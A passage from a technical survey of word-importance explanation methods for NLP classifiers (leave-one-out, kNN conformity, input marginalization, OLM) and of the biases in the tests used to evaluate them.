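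Feng and colleagues say that temperature scaling does not reduce overconfidence on specific inputs such as their reduced texts. A temperature T above 1 does make predictions on those texts less confident, but it does the same for whole texts, because T does not depend on whether a text has lost its evidence.

### Counting similar training examples

In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), three members of the same team, proposed a different measure of confidence. They kept the trained network but replaced its softmax, the final step, which turns logits into probabilities, with Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN). Papernot and McDaniel (2018) had developed this method for images in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*.

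The method relies on hidden representations, the vectors that each layer of a network computes on the way to its output. Texts that the network processes similarly have similar vectors. After training, the analyst runs every training text through the network and stores the vectors from each layer with a label. For a new text, the method finds the k stored vectors closest to the new one at each layer. The label with the most support among these neighbours becomes the prediction, and its share of them is the conformity:

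conformity(x, y) = neighbours of x with label y, over all layers / (k × number of layers)

Conformity LOO is the ordinary LOO formula with this number in place of the probability, where y is the label predicted for the full text:

score of token i = conformity(x, y) − conformity(x without i, y)

Wallace and colleagues used k = 75. With five layers, each text has 375 neighbours. If 360 of them are positive for a full review and 240 after the loss of "superb", conformity falls from 0.96 to 0.64 and the word scores 0.32. (These counts are invented.)

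Papernot and McDaniel stored the true training labels, whereas Wallace and colleagues describe storing the network's own predictions for the training texts. Papernot and McDaniel also added a calibration step, which compares the number of dissenting neighbours with the numbers for held-out examples. They call the share of held-out examples with at least as many dissenting neighbours credibility. On images unlike the training data, credibility was below 10 per cent, while an ordinary network's confidence was 20 to 50 per cent. That result is the main reason to expect conformity to fall when the evidence in a text is removed. Wallace and colleagues found that the calibration step did not improve their word scores.

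### What conformity LOO highlighted

Wallace and colleagues tested a bidirectional LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short word patterns. Their datasets were the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, customer reviews, question types (TREC), opinion polarity (MPQA), subjectivity (SUBJ) and SNLI. Replacing the softmax with DkNN changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 86.7 to 86.6 per cent on the treebank and from 81.2 to 81.0 per cent on SNLI.

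They compared explanations from conformity LOO with those from ordinary confidence LOO and gradient scores on the treebank. They divided each word's score by the total for its sentence and counted the word as highlighted if the result was above 0.05. In sentences averaging 20.23 words, conformity LOO highlighted an average of 3.65 words, gradient scores 5.32 and confidence LOO 5.79. In "an intelligent fiction about learning through cultural clash", gradient scores and confidence LOO highlighted almost half of the words, including "fiction" and "clash".

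These counts can be unstable. If every word in an average sentence had the same score, each would have a share of 0.049, just under the threshold, so a small change could highlight many words or none. Dividing by the total also hides the size of the scores. Twenty scores of 0.001 look the same as twenty scores of 0.1, so a reader cannot tell when the classifier barely reacted to any of the words.

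Wallace and colleagues also tried temperature scaling as a baseline. Its highlights looked comparable to those of ordinary confidence LOO, as expected from the arithmetic above. They do not report a log-odds baseline, which would have been the most direct comparison for saturation.

Wallace and colleagues also tested words whose usual sentiment is misleading. They replaced "great" in positive reviews with phrases such as "terribly awesome", which gave 66 examples, and ranked the words from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.1 in gradient scores and 1.68 in confidence LOO, so both methods usually ranked it as the most negative word. Its average rank in conformity LOO was 7.9. They count this as a success for conformity LOO because "terribly" only intensifies the praise. But if deleting "terribly" raises the classifier's probability of "positive", confidence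 LOO correctly reveals a mistake in the classifier, and conformity LOO makes that mistake harder to see.

The evidence from SNLI is more useful for finding faults. Other researchers had already identified annotation artifacts, which are words in the hypotheses that correlate with a label because of how crowd workers wrote the sentences. Wallace and colleagues measured the average importance rank of five artifacts for each label, where 1 means the most important word in the hypothesis.

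| Label | Artifact | Conformity LOO | Confidence LOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal | 2.00 | 4.73 |
| Entailment | outside | 4.08 | 4.80 |
| Neutral | tall | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| Neutral | competition | 2.33 | 5.56 |
| Contradiction | nobody | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Contradiction | no | 2.53 | 5.74 |

Conformity LOO ranked 14 of the 15 artifacts higher than confidence LOO did, and the two methods tied on the remaining one, "nobody". In one case the model wrongly predicted that a man in a blue shirt "is wearing a black shirt", and conformity LOO gave high importance to "wearing" instead of the colour.

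This is good evidence that conformity LOO can direct an analyst to suspicious words, but weaker evidence that the classifier relies on those words as much as their ranks suggest. Artifacts are by definition words associated with one label in the dataset. Conformity counts labels among training examples, so conformity LOO could rank artifacts highly even where the softmax makes less use of them. Settling this would require changing the artifacts and checking how often the original classifier's predicted label changes.

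### Saturation and redundancy

Conformity helps with saturation only if removing a word changes the mix of labels among the review's nearest neighbours. Suppose again that removing "superb" lowers the probability by only 0.0155. If the shortened review now lies among a mixture of positive and negative training reviews, conformity falls sharply and shows an effect that was barely visible in the probability. But if all its neighbours at every layer are still positive, conformity stays at 1 and the score is exactly zero. Log-odds would show the effect in both cases.

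Conformity therefore also has a flat region, and it changes in steps. With 375 neighbours, the smallest possible change is about 0.003, so smaller effects do not show up in the score. Conformity can correct confidence that similar training examples do not support, which is a narrower problem than saturation in general.

Even that correction depends on the hidden representations. If a network gives "did" nearly the same vector as the full Tesla question, both will have the same neighbours and the same conformity. The search also always returns 75 neighbours, however distant, and their labels may happen to agree. Wallace and colleagues do not report conformity on the reduced texts that motivated their method, so it is unclear how often conformity would have fallen.

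Conformity LOO does not solve the problem of redundancy. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes gives no word a significant score, for example when a positive review expresses its sentiment in four different ways. Removing one expression leaves the review among other positive reviews, much as classifier B in the worked example keeps its logit while any adjective remains. They say their method has higher precision but slightly lower recall than confidence-based scores. Lower recall could make things worse for a reader whose problem is that many words score near zero.

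### The price, and which classifier the scores describe

A 20-word review already needs 21 runs of the model. With five layers, conformity LOO adds 105 neighbour searches, and the analyst must store five vectors for every training text. Papernot and McDaniel sped up the search with hashing, which groups similar vectors but can miss some neighbours. Wallace and colleagues instead used a k-d tree, an index that is slower but finds neighbours more accurately. The method also requires access to the hidden layers and the training data, so it cannot be used on most commercial models that users can reach only through an interface.

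Conformity LOO explains the DkNN classifier directly, but it explains the original softmax classifier only as far as the two behave alike. Their nearly equal accuracy does not show that they do, because two classifiers can make the same number of errors on different texts. Even if they agreed on every whole review, they could still differ on the unrealistic texts that Lin and colleagues describe, which removing a word can produce. DkNN also counts neighbours at every layer, so a word can score highly because removing it changes the representation at an early layer, even if later layers cancel the change before it reaches the softmax.

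If an organisation also uses DkNN to make its decisions, this objection no longer applies. Otherwise, a low conformity score is best understood to mean that little similar training data supports the label, and an analyst still needs the original probabilities to learn what the deployed classifier does.

### Nearest neighbours in transformers

Later researchers have applied nearest-neighbour methods to transformers, mostly to retrieve examples. In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) searched for neighbours of last-layer vectors from BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and related datasets. They kept the softmax prediction when its confidence was high and used the neighbours' vote when it was low.

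Rajani and colleagues also tested whether the retrieved examples mattered to the model. They removed the 10 per cent of training examples that the search retrieved most often, then retrained BERT on a small SNLI set. Its performance fell by 4.6 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for random removals. The neighbours of one misclassified pair revealed a false association between colours and contradiction, but Wallace and colleagues had found no neighbours on SNLI or the treebank that made sense to people. To highlight words, though, Rajani and colleagues used LIME, which perturbs the text and records the classifier's ordinary output.

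In *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, Vellore and Jha (2026) tested a method that compares a text's average distance to neighbours that have a given label with its distance to neighbours that have other labels. Unlike a simple count, this method uses how far away the neighbours are. On four BERT and RoBERTa models it often improved accuracy slightly, but it needed tuning for each model and dataset. Early or intermediate layers often worked best, whereas Rajani and colleagues had the best results with the last layer. Some configurations of the largest model ran out of GPU memory on long texts.

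The failures Vellore and Jha report confirm that neighbours can repeat a network's mistakes. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the smallest BERT model labelled 906 of 1,237 "false" examples as "true", which they attribute to vectors that were too similar across the two classes. They present the retrieved neighbours as a consistency check, and explicitly not as a causal explanation. Neither they nor Rajani and colleagues removed words one at a time to see how the neighbours changed, so their experiments don't show whether conformity would distinguish between the words of a text any better than confidence does in BERT or RoBERTa.

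## Replacing a word with plausible alternatives: input marginalization

Conformity LOO measures the classifier's response differently, but the classifier still receives a text with a word missing. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) instead replaces the word with likely alternatives.

Kim and colleagues argue that LOO assigns too much importance to unimportant words. Replacing a token with zero or the padding token creates a sentence unlike the training data, and neural networks tend to be less confident about such inputs. LOO attributes this drop in confidence to the missing token. In their example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowers the probability to 0.890, which gives the comma a score of 2.53 on the base-2 log-odds scale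 they use. If many unimportant tokens get similarly inflated scores, the important ones no longer stand out.

Kim and colleagues do not measure how often damaged sentences lower confidence, and in tests by Feng and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues, networks often stayed confident on texts that were far more damaged. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) still raises the objection to these stand-ins. It describes zero vectors and padding tokens as states that language models trained to predict the next word never learned to treat as missing information.

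### Averaging over likely words

Input marginalization (IM) scores a token in four steps:

1. Replace the token with the mask token and run BERT, which gives every token in its vocabulary a likelihood of appearing there.
2. Put each candidate in the gap and run the classifier on the completed sentence.
3. Average the classifier's probabilities, weighting each by the candidate's likelihood.
4. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original prediction.

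If q(w) is BERT's likelihood for candidate w, then

m = Σ q(w) × f(x with w in place of token i)

score of token i = log-odds(f(x)) − log-odds(m)

Only BERT receives the mask token. The classifier receives complete sentences, so it can be any kind of network. The original token stays among the candidates, and for the comma it dominates them:

| Candidate | BERT's likelihood | Probability of "positive" |
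|---|---|---|
| , | 0.978 | 0.979 |
| a | 0.009 | 0.977 |
| not | 0.002 | 0.457 |

If we use only these three candidates and rescale their weights to add up to 1, m is 0.978 and the comma scores 0.07 instead of 2.53. "Not" would cut the probability by more than half, but BERT assigns it such a low likelihood that it hardly affects the average.

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and a full average would need one classifier run for each. Kim and colleagues therefore keep only candidates with a likelihood above 10⁻⁵ and rescale their weights. This left 791 candidates on average, and the resulting scores had a 0.9999 correlation with those from the full vocabulary. A likelihood cut-off works better than a fixed number of candidates because some positions allow many more words than others. A cut-off of 10⁻⁴ left 171 candidates on average and gave a correlation of 0.9988, while always using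 the 1,000 likeliest candidates gave 0.9958.

Even with the cut-off, a 20-token review needs about 15,800 classifier runs, compared with 21 for LOO. To save time, Pham and colleagues used only the ten most likely candidates. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with those from the original method, so the shortcut can noticeably change the explanation of an individual text.

IM can also score several tokens together. For two tokens, the analyst masks both, puts a candidate in one gap and then uses BERT to compute the likelihoods of candidates for the other. Each pair of candidates is weighted by the product of its two likelihoods. Joint scoring could expose redundancy between two words, but with 791 candidates per gap, scoring one pair of tokens takes about 626,000 classifier runs. Kim and colleagues scored only single tokens in their quantitative tests. *Using Interpretation Methods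 for Model Enhancement* (2024) makes joint scores practical to compute by averaging over a sample of replacements. It trains a classifier by comparing the joint score of words that count as evidence for the label with that of an equal number of other words.

### The original evidence

Kim and colleagues trained a CNN, a bidirectional LSTM and a BERT classifier on SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and another LSTM on SNLI. They did not tune the models extensively for accuracy. On SST-2, BERT reached 85.8 per cent, the LSTM 77.5 and the CNN 73.0, while Harbecke and Alt reached 94.5 per cent with RoBERTa in the same year. The original tests therefore provide little evidence about the accurate, highly confident classifiers for which saturation is a particular concern.

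The main test, AUC_rep, measures the area under a deletion curve, but replaces the highest-ranked tokens with words sampled from BERT instead of removing them. It stops after a fifth of the tokens because BERT's suggestions become less reliable as more of the sentence disappears. On 700 SST-2 sentences, the average area (lower is better) was 0.4972 for IM, 0.5170 for LOO with the unknown-word token and 0.5284 for LOO with zero. In a separate comparison, IM also scored better than four other methods, which ranged from DeepLIFT at 0.5261 to LIME at 0.6618.

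Kim and colleagues left out the mask token because it did not appear in their classifiers' training data. Training on masked text would remove this objection. Using the unknown-word token instead of zero was alone enough to close over a third of the gap between zero replacement and input marginalization. They report neither error margins nor a random ranking for comparison.

The test also favours IM at the first step, just as an ordinary deletion curve favours LOO, and a 20-token sentence has only four steps. Pham and colleagues reproduced IM and obtained a similar area of 0.4824, but they dispute its advantage over plain deletion.

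Two other tests used the sentiment tags that treebank annotators gave to individual words. In 100 sentences, an average of 72 per cent of the positive words were among IM's ten highest-scoring tokens, compared with 64 per cent for LOO with zero. Ten tokens are about half of an average sentence, so a random ranking would find about 50 per cent.

Across 500 explanations, neutral words had an average score of 0.053 with IM and 0.175 with zero. This supports the claim that IM gives unimportant words lower scores. The comma in the opening example seems to be an extreme case, since its score with zero was about 14 times the 0.175 average. But Kim and colleagues do not report the average score of the sentiment words. If IM shrank those scores by the same factor, the sentiment words would stand out no more than they do with zero.

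IM's scores also depend on the language model. Kim and colleagues compared ordinary BERT with a version they had trained further on SST-2. With the further-trained version, the score of "film" in "A deep and meaningful film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" in another review fell from 0.631 to 0.321. They consider this an improvement, since neither word expresses sentiment. But the classifier was the same each time, so the change came entirely from the language model.

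### Harbecke and Alt's version

Harbecke and Alt independently developed almost the same method, which they call OLM, for occlusion and language modeling. It measures a difference in probability instead of log-odds:

score of word i = f(x) − Σ q(w) × f(x with w in place of word i)

They replace whole words and punctuation marks, and estimate the average from 100 BERT samples per position. Their main concern is again broken grammar. If a classifier treats ungrammatical text as negative, deletion could give every word a high score in a positive review and a low score in a negative one.

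A second measure, OLM-S, is the standard deviation of the classifier's output over the candidates:

sensitivity at position i = √( Σ q(w) × (f(x with w in place of word i) − μ)² )

Here μ is the weighted average from the first formula. OLM-S measures how much the output varies between likely words in that position, regardless of the original word. Suppose f(x) is 0.6, and half of the candidates raise it to 0.9 while the other half lower it to 0.3. OLM gives the original word a score of zero, but OLM-S is 0.3. If both measures are close to zero, the output hardly changes whichever likely word is there. Harbecke and Alt suggest using OLM-S to check their suspicion that classifiers of longer texts are insensitive to single words.

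They also propose the class zero-sum axiom for explanation methods, which requires a word's scores for all classes to add up to zero. OLM satisfies it because the class probabilities add up to 1. The axiom conflicts with completeness, under which the word scores for each class must add up to that class's probability, but not with the efficiency axiom for Shapley values, under which the scores add up to a difference between two outputs. IM's log-odds scores add up to zero for two classes, but generally not for three.

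Harbecke and Alt used RoBERTa classifiers on SST-2, MNLI and CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. For each sentence, they computed the correlation between the word scores from different methods, then averaged these correlations. The last row comes from Harbecke's thesis.

| Methods compared | MNLI | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLM and deletion | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
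| OLM and unknown-word token | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| OLM and integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| OLM and OLM-S | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

The choice of replacement changes the explanation, but these correlations don't show which explanation is better. On SST-2, OLM agreed much more closely with OLM-S, which ignores the original word, than with deletion. This may be partly due to how OLM and OLM-S are calculated. If a classifier returns only values near 0 or 1 and a share s of the likelihood belongs to candidates that reverse its prediction, OLM is about s and OLM-S is about √(s(1 − s)), so both rise with s until it reaches one half.

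The method has a weakness on CoLA because BERT tends to propose words that make a sentence grammatical, even when the original was not. Harbecke compared 165 unacceptable and 678 acceptable sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly with a probability of at least 0.9. The average word score was 0.275 in the unacceptable sentences and 0.038 in the acceptable ones. In "This teacher is a genius", no word scored above 0.056. Scores for acceptable sentences are close to uniform because BERT rarely proposes a word that would break the grammar, so these scores don't show that the classifier ignores the words.

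### A different question

IM and OLM measure how the classifier's output changes when another likely word replaces the original, whereas deletion measures the change when the word is absent. Harbecke describes this replacement as removing the information a word provides while keeping the structure of the sentence.

The two questions can have very different answers. A RoBERTa classifier gave "good film, but very glum" a 0.98 probability of being positive, and deletion assigned almost all the importance to "good". OLM also gave "glum" a positive score, because BERT replaced it with "bad" in 26 of 100 samples, and "good film, but very bad" gets a probability of only 0.003. "Glum" supports a positive prediction only in comparison with words like "bad". The score for "film" was also affected. BERT's input did not show that the text was a film review, so BERT proposed words such as "news" and "idea",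 which made the prediction negative.

Comparing a word with other words can still reveal effects that deletion misses. In "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", only Harbecke and Alt's two measures gave "forced" a high value. BERT's suggested replacements included "warm", "beautiful" and "nice", each of which reversed the negative prediction. The classifier is therefore sensitive to the word in that position, but it may not have needed "forced" to predict a negative label, because the strong positive words could have reversed the prediction by themselves.

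Substitution can also hide a real effect when the original word is predictable. Replacing a word with itself doesn't change the classifier's output, so a score measured in probability cannot exceed 1 − q(original word). The comma in the opening example had a likelihood of 0.978, so its score cannot exceed 0.022, even if every other candidate would reduce the classifier's probability to zero. Harbecke argues that a word BERT can predict almost with certainty adds negligible information. This is reasonable as a claim about the text, but a classifier may still depend heavily on such a word.

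Substitution can help with saturation, because contrary evidence may move a confident classifier further than missing evidence does. Classifier A from the worked example gives the review "Superb cast, gorgeous photography, brilliant script" a probability of 0.9975. Suppose every candidate for "superb" either adds 2 to the logit, as "superb" does, or subtracts 2, as "awful" might. A negative candidate lowers the probability to 0.8808, while deletion lowers it to 0.9820. If negative candidates have more than about 13 per cent of the total likelihood, the substitution score, measured in probability, is higher than the deletion score.

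In classifier B, replacing "superb" with any candidate leaves the output unchanged, because the other two adjectives keep the logit at 6. A real classifier might react to "Awful cast", but redundancy also makes that candidate less likely, because "Gorgeous photography, brilliant script" both supports the positive prediction and raises the probability BERT gives to further praise. Harbecke acknowledges a similar problem in the review of the "glum" film, where two of the words "good", "but" and "glum" may determine the sentiment of the third.

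### Substitutes from large language models

More recent methods choose specific substitutes instead of averaging over all likely words. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) uses GPT-4o mini to replace words with neutral alternatives that fit the sentence. Another version uses antonyms from a lexical database. An antonym is a very different baseline from a neutral word, so the size of the scores depends on which version the analyst chooses.

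*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill masked positions while keeping every other word unchanged. For each text, it generates ten versions intended to preserve the classifier's label and ten intended to change it. It then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs to get the word scores.

The LIME-LLM study tested BERT classifiers on 50 texts each from SST-2, CoLA and HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, and compared each method's word-importance scores with human highlights. It measured agreement by ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect match. On SST-2, LIME-LLM scored 0.681, which was 34 per cent higher than ordinary LIME but only slightly higher than integrated gradients at 0.665. The CoLA texts were all unacceptable sentences, the class in which Harbecke had found large substitution scores.

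Agreement with human highlights is weak evidence here that the scores show what the classifier relies on. The method tends to mask words that already have high importance scores, such as strong sentiment words, and prompts Claude with the label the new text should have. Claude's knowledge of which words express sentiment therefore influences the substitutes, and could bring the scores closer to human judgements even where the classifier relies on something else.

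## A re-test of input marginalization against plain deletion

Kim and colleagues compared input marginalization (IM) only with versions of LOO that replace the word with the padding token or the unknown-word token. They left out the simplest version, which just deletes the word. Pham and colleagues added plain deletion and ran six tests, though not every test on every task. IM clearly won only the test that Kim and colleagues had designed.

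Pham and colleagues released a preprint in 2021 and published the conference version in November 2022. They fine-tuned a BERT classifier for each of three tasks, SST-2, e-SNLI and MultiRC. e-SNLI is a version of SNLI in which crowd workers highlighted the words behind each label. In MultiRC, the classifier receives a paragraph, a question and a candidate answer, and decides whether the answer is true. The texts average about 20, 24 and 299 tokens respectively. Accuracy was 92.66 per cent on SST-2, 90.92 on e-SNLI and 69.10 on MultiRC. The SST-2 classifier was more accurate than the BERT model in the original study, which reached 85.8 per cent. Pham and colleagues computed the LOO scores in log-odds, to match IM.

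### Why each method wins its own test

Pham and colleagues ran two forms of the deletion-curve test, in which a smaller area under the curve is better. One deletes the tokens, and the other replaces each token with BERT's most likely suggestion, much like AUC_rep, the test Kim and colleagues used.

| Task and test | LOO, deletion | LOO, unknown-word token | LOO, padding token | IM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
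| SST-2, deletion | 0.4241 | 0.4464 | 0.4374 | 0.4732 |
| e-SNLI, deletion | 0.2506 | 0.3742 | 0.2798 | 0.3912 |
| SST-2, BERT replacement | 0.5065 | 0.5047 | 0.4970 | 0.4922 |
| e-SNLI, BERT replacement | 0.3328 | 0.3636 | 0.3240 | 0.2816 |

IM has the worst score whenever the test deletes words and the best whenever BERT replaces them. Pham and colleagues found the same pattern on SST-2 when they took the replacement words from RoBERTa. IM scored 0.4981 against 0.4416 for plain deletion in the deletion test, and 0.4798 against 0.4998 in the replacement test (lower is better).

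For example, suppose a text contains two influential words, and BERT can predict the first almost perfectly from its context but not the second. Suppose also that deleting the first word lowers the classifier's probability from 0.99 to 0.60, while deleting the second lowers it to 0.80, so LOO ranks the first word higher. IM ranks the second higher, because BERT nearly always predicts the original first word as its own replacement, and the classifier's average probability over the replacements hardly changes.

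In the deletion test, LOO's curve first falls to 0.60 and IM's to 0.80, so LOO scores better. In the replacement test, BERT puts LOO's first word back, so LOO's curve stays at 0.99, while IM's falls to perhaps 0.85. IM now scores better, although the classifier and both explanations are unchanged.

This probably also explains why the padding and unknown-word versions of LOO beat IM in the deletion test, although neither deletes anything. Both always replace the original word, whereas IM often puts it back. The two tests alter the text in different ways, so the same difference in area need not mean the same thing in both. LOO's larger lead under deletion (0.049 on SST-2, compared with IM's lead of 0.014 under replacement) therefore doesn't show that LOO is the better method.

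*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reported this bias shortly before Pham and colleagues, who believed they were the first to document it. It used a BERT classifier with 86.4 per cent accuracy on SST-2. Under deletion the areas were 0.526 for LOO and 0.588 for IM, and under BERT replacement they were 0.666 and 0.617. This amounts to an independent replication. The areas differ a lot from those of Pham and colleagues, but areas from different classifiers are hard to compare. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) points out that a change in a model's calibration is enough to alter the result of such a test.

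Ju and colleagues also tested a third method, HEDGE, which splits a text into smaller and smaller spans and scores each span by replacing the other words with padding. HEDGE came last in all four combinations of measure and removal rule. So they wrote two more tests that replace the unimportant words with padding, and HEDGE came first in both. They could make any of the three methods rank first by choosing how the test altered the text.

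They argue that a deletion test is itself an explanation method. If it removes only one token, it is leave-one-out (LOO). A high score on the test therefore shows that two explanation methods resemble each other, but not that either describes the classifier correctly. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) prove that LOO, by definition, achieves the best possible result on two such tests. The first checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the label. The second computes the rank correlation between the importance scores and the effects of removing each word alone.

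The problem also occurs with images. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared three explanation methods for image classifiers by removing the most important regions first. Integrated gradients ranked first when the test filled the gaps with pieces of other training images, and last when an image generator filled them. Removing the least important regions first reversed both results. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that someone could make harmless-looking changes to a test's settings until a preferred method wins. It recommends ranking methods across many settings.

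Blücher and colleagues propose a different fix, which is to measure the area between two curves, one drawn by removing the most important features first and the other by removing the least important first. A random ranking gives roughly the same curve both ways, so its area is close to zero whatever the replacement rule. With this measure, the rankings of explanation methods agreed across 40 ways of removing image regions. Neither Pham and colleagues nor Ju and colleagues compared IM with LOO this way, so we don't know which would score better on text.

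### Retraining on the damaged texts

ROAR avoids part of this difficulty by retraining. Pham and colleagues scored every example in the SST-2 training and development sets, removed the highest-scoring 10, 20 or 30 per cent of tokens from each, and trained five new classifiers on the result. They also tried replacing the tokens using BERT instead of removing them. The table gives the new classifiers' mean accuracy in per cent. Lower accuracy indicates a better scoring method. Mean accuracy was 92.62 with no tokens removed.

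| Tokens removed | LOO | IM | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, deleted | 74.59 | 76.22 | 89.22 |
| 20%, deleted | 68.94 | 70.07 | 87.75 |
| 30%, deleted | 67.89 | 66.54 | 85.62 |
| 10%, replaced | 76.79 | 77.36 | 89.38 |
| 20%, replaced | 71.95 | 71.56 | 88.23 |
| 30%, replaced | 67.62 | 67.68 | 85.21 |

LOO has the lower accuracy in four of the six rows and IM in the other two. Only the first row's difference is statistically significant (p = 0.037), and it is weak support for LOO, because six independent comparisons with no real difference would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 26 per cent of the time. The two methods are tied here, and both are far better than random.

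Retraining has its own weakness, because a new image classifier can learn to recognise a class from the shape of the removed area. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) found that image tests that use retraining depend heavily on this leaked information. Text could leak in a similar way. If an explanation removes praise from positive reviews and complaints from negative ones, the pattern of what is missing depends on the label, and a retrained classifier might learn that pattern. Such a leak would raise accuracy for LOO and IM but not for random tokens, so the real gap between the methods and the random ranking may be larger than the table shows.

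### Human highlights

The comparison with human highlights looks worse for IM. Pham and colleagues ignored negative scores, highlighted every token above a threshold and compared the result with the annotators' highlights. Precision is the share of highlighted tokens that annotators had also marked, recall is the share of the annotators' tokens that the method highlighted, and F1 combines the two. For e-SNLI, they compared the highlights first with words that at least two annotators had marked, then with only those that all three had marked. Each cell below gives the IM result first and the LOO result second.

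| Dataset | Share of tokens annotators marked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 37% | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.52 / 0.53 |
| e-SNLI, two annotators | 18% | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
| e-SNLI, three annotators | 9% | 0.38 / 0.47 | 0.57 / 0.59 | 0.46 / 0.52 |
| MultiRC | 16% | 0.18 / 0.19 | 0.06 / 0.29 | 0.09 / 0.23 |

Pham and colleagues conclude that LOO agrees substantially better with human annotators on all three datasets, which is too strong for SST. On that dataset, IM highlighted 30 per cent of the tokens and LOO 40 per cent, so IM found fewer of the annotators' words, but a slightly larger share of the tokens it highlighted matched theirs. This fits the earlier finding by Kim and colleagues that IM gives neutral words lower scores than LOO with the padding token does.

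The choice of threshold may explain part of the large gap on MultiRC. Pham and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and reported each method at its best one. On SST and MultiRC, the best threshold for both methods was 0.05, the lowest they tried, so a lower one might have been better. IM's scores on MultiRC averaged only 0.02 in absolute value, so most tokens had little chance of being highlighted. That would lower recall even if IM ranked the tokens well. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) cites research on medical images in which arbitrary cut-offs greatly changed the apparent performance, and notes that few researchers have examined this bias in tests of explanations.

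Another, older objection is that a classifier may not use the evidence a person would. Ju and colleagues trained BERT on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, and then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original answer 64.0 per cent of the time, and in most of those cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A person would highlight words in the question, but for many of these examples a faithful explanation should give those words scores near zero. MultiRC is a similar reading task, and nobody knows how much the MultiRC classifier relied on the sentences that annotators marked.

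### Random weights

In the last of the six tests, Pham and colleagues replaced the weights in the classifier's final layer with random ones and scored the same words again. They did this three times on each dataset, SST-2 and e-SNLI. On SST-2, 71.41 per cent of the LOO scores changed sign, compared with 62.27 per cent of the IM scores. On e-SNLI, the figures were 56.07 and 49.57 per cent.

Pham and colleagues read the lower figures as a sign that IM is insensitive to the classifier. But about half of the scores would change sign if the new signs were unrelated to the old ones, and IM is close to or above half on both tasks. Three random layers per task are also very few, since each layer may by chance favour the original labels or their opposites.

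The second measure is more informative. The average score changed by 0.46 for LOO and 0.31 for IM on SST-2, and by 0.26 for LOO and 0.16 for IM on e-SNLI. The difference on SST-2 could be partly because IM's scores were smaller to begin with. But on e-SNLI, both methods had an average absolute score of 0.15, and IM's scores still changed much less.

The tests support the claim that IM has no demonstrated advantage over plain deletion, and give weaker support to the claim that it is worse. Both methods have remained in use. *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement* includes an IM variant among its training methods. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses LOO as its reference measure of how much a source in a language model's context contributes to the response, calculated as the change in the response's log-probability when the source is removed. The rest of that paper is about approximating this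 measure with less computation.

### When BERT puts the same word back

Pham and colleagues trace IM's weaknesses to words that BERT can easily guess. They masked single words and recorded BERT's first suggestion.

| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT restores the original word, all tokens | 48.94% | 59.43% | 64.78% |
| BERT restores the original word, human highlights | 41.25% | 42.74% | 68.55% |
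| Mean likelihood of the restored word | 0.8229 | 0.8146 | 0.8556 |

In one e-SNLI pair, the premise is "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" and the hypothesis has them preparing cars for racing. The words "hot air balloons" make the pair a contradiction, but IM scores all three near zero. When each word is masked in turn, BERT gives "hot" a likelihood of 0.9997, "air" 0.9877 and "balloons" 0.9628, so IM compares the premise almost entirely with itself. The scores for these words therefore depend almost entirely on BERT, and they stayed near zero after each of the three randomizations of the classifier's final layer.

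LOO can also give "hot" a low score, since "air balloons" means much the same as "hot air balloons". Unlike IM's score, though, LOO's could be high if deleting the word changed the classifier's output a lot.

Pham and colleagues go on to say that a typical likelihood of 0.81 sets an empirical upper bound of 0.19 on a word's IM score. This is correct for scores measured in probability, which cannot exceed 1 − q, where q is the likelihood of the original word. More exactly, the limit is (1 − q) × f(x), because the average over the candidates cannot fall below q × f(x). But IM scores are differences in log-odds, and there the limit is

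log-odds(f(x)) − log-odds(q × f(x))

The next table evaluates both limits. (Pham and colleagues do not give these figures; they follow from the two formulas. The log-odds are in base 2, so the unit is the bit.)

| Classifier's probability f(x) | Likelihood of the original word q | Limit in probability | Limit in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 4.6 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.04 bits |
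| 0.9996 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 9.2 bits |
| 0.9996 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.8 bits |

A limit of 4.6 bits hardly restricts the score. The paper's own examples include scores far above 0.19. The original version of IM gives "solid" a score of 6.16 in "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis", which the classifier labels positive with a confidence of 0.9994. The limit also rises with the classifier's confidence, because log-odds increase steeply as a probability approaches 1. For a word as predictable as "hot", the limit is 0.04 bits at a confidence of 0.99 and 0.8 bits at 0.9996.

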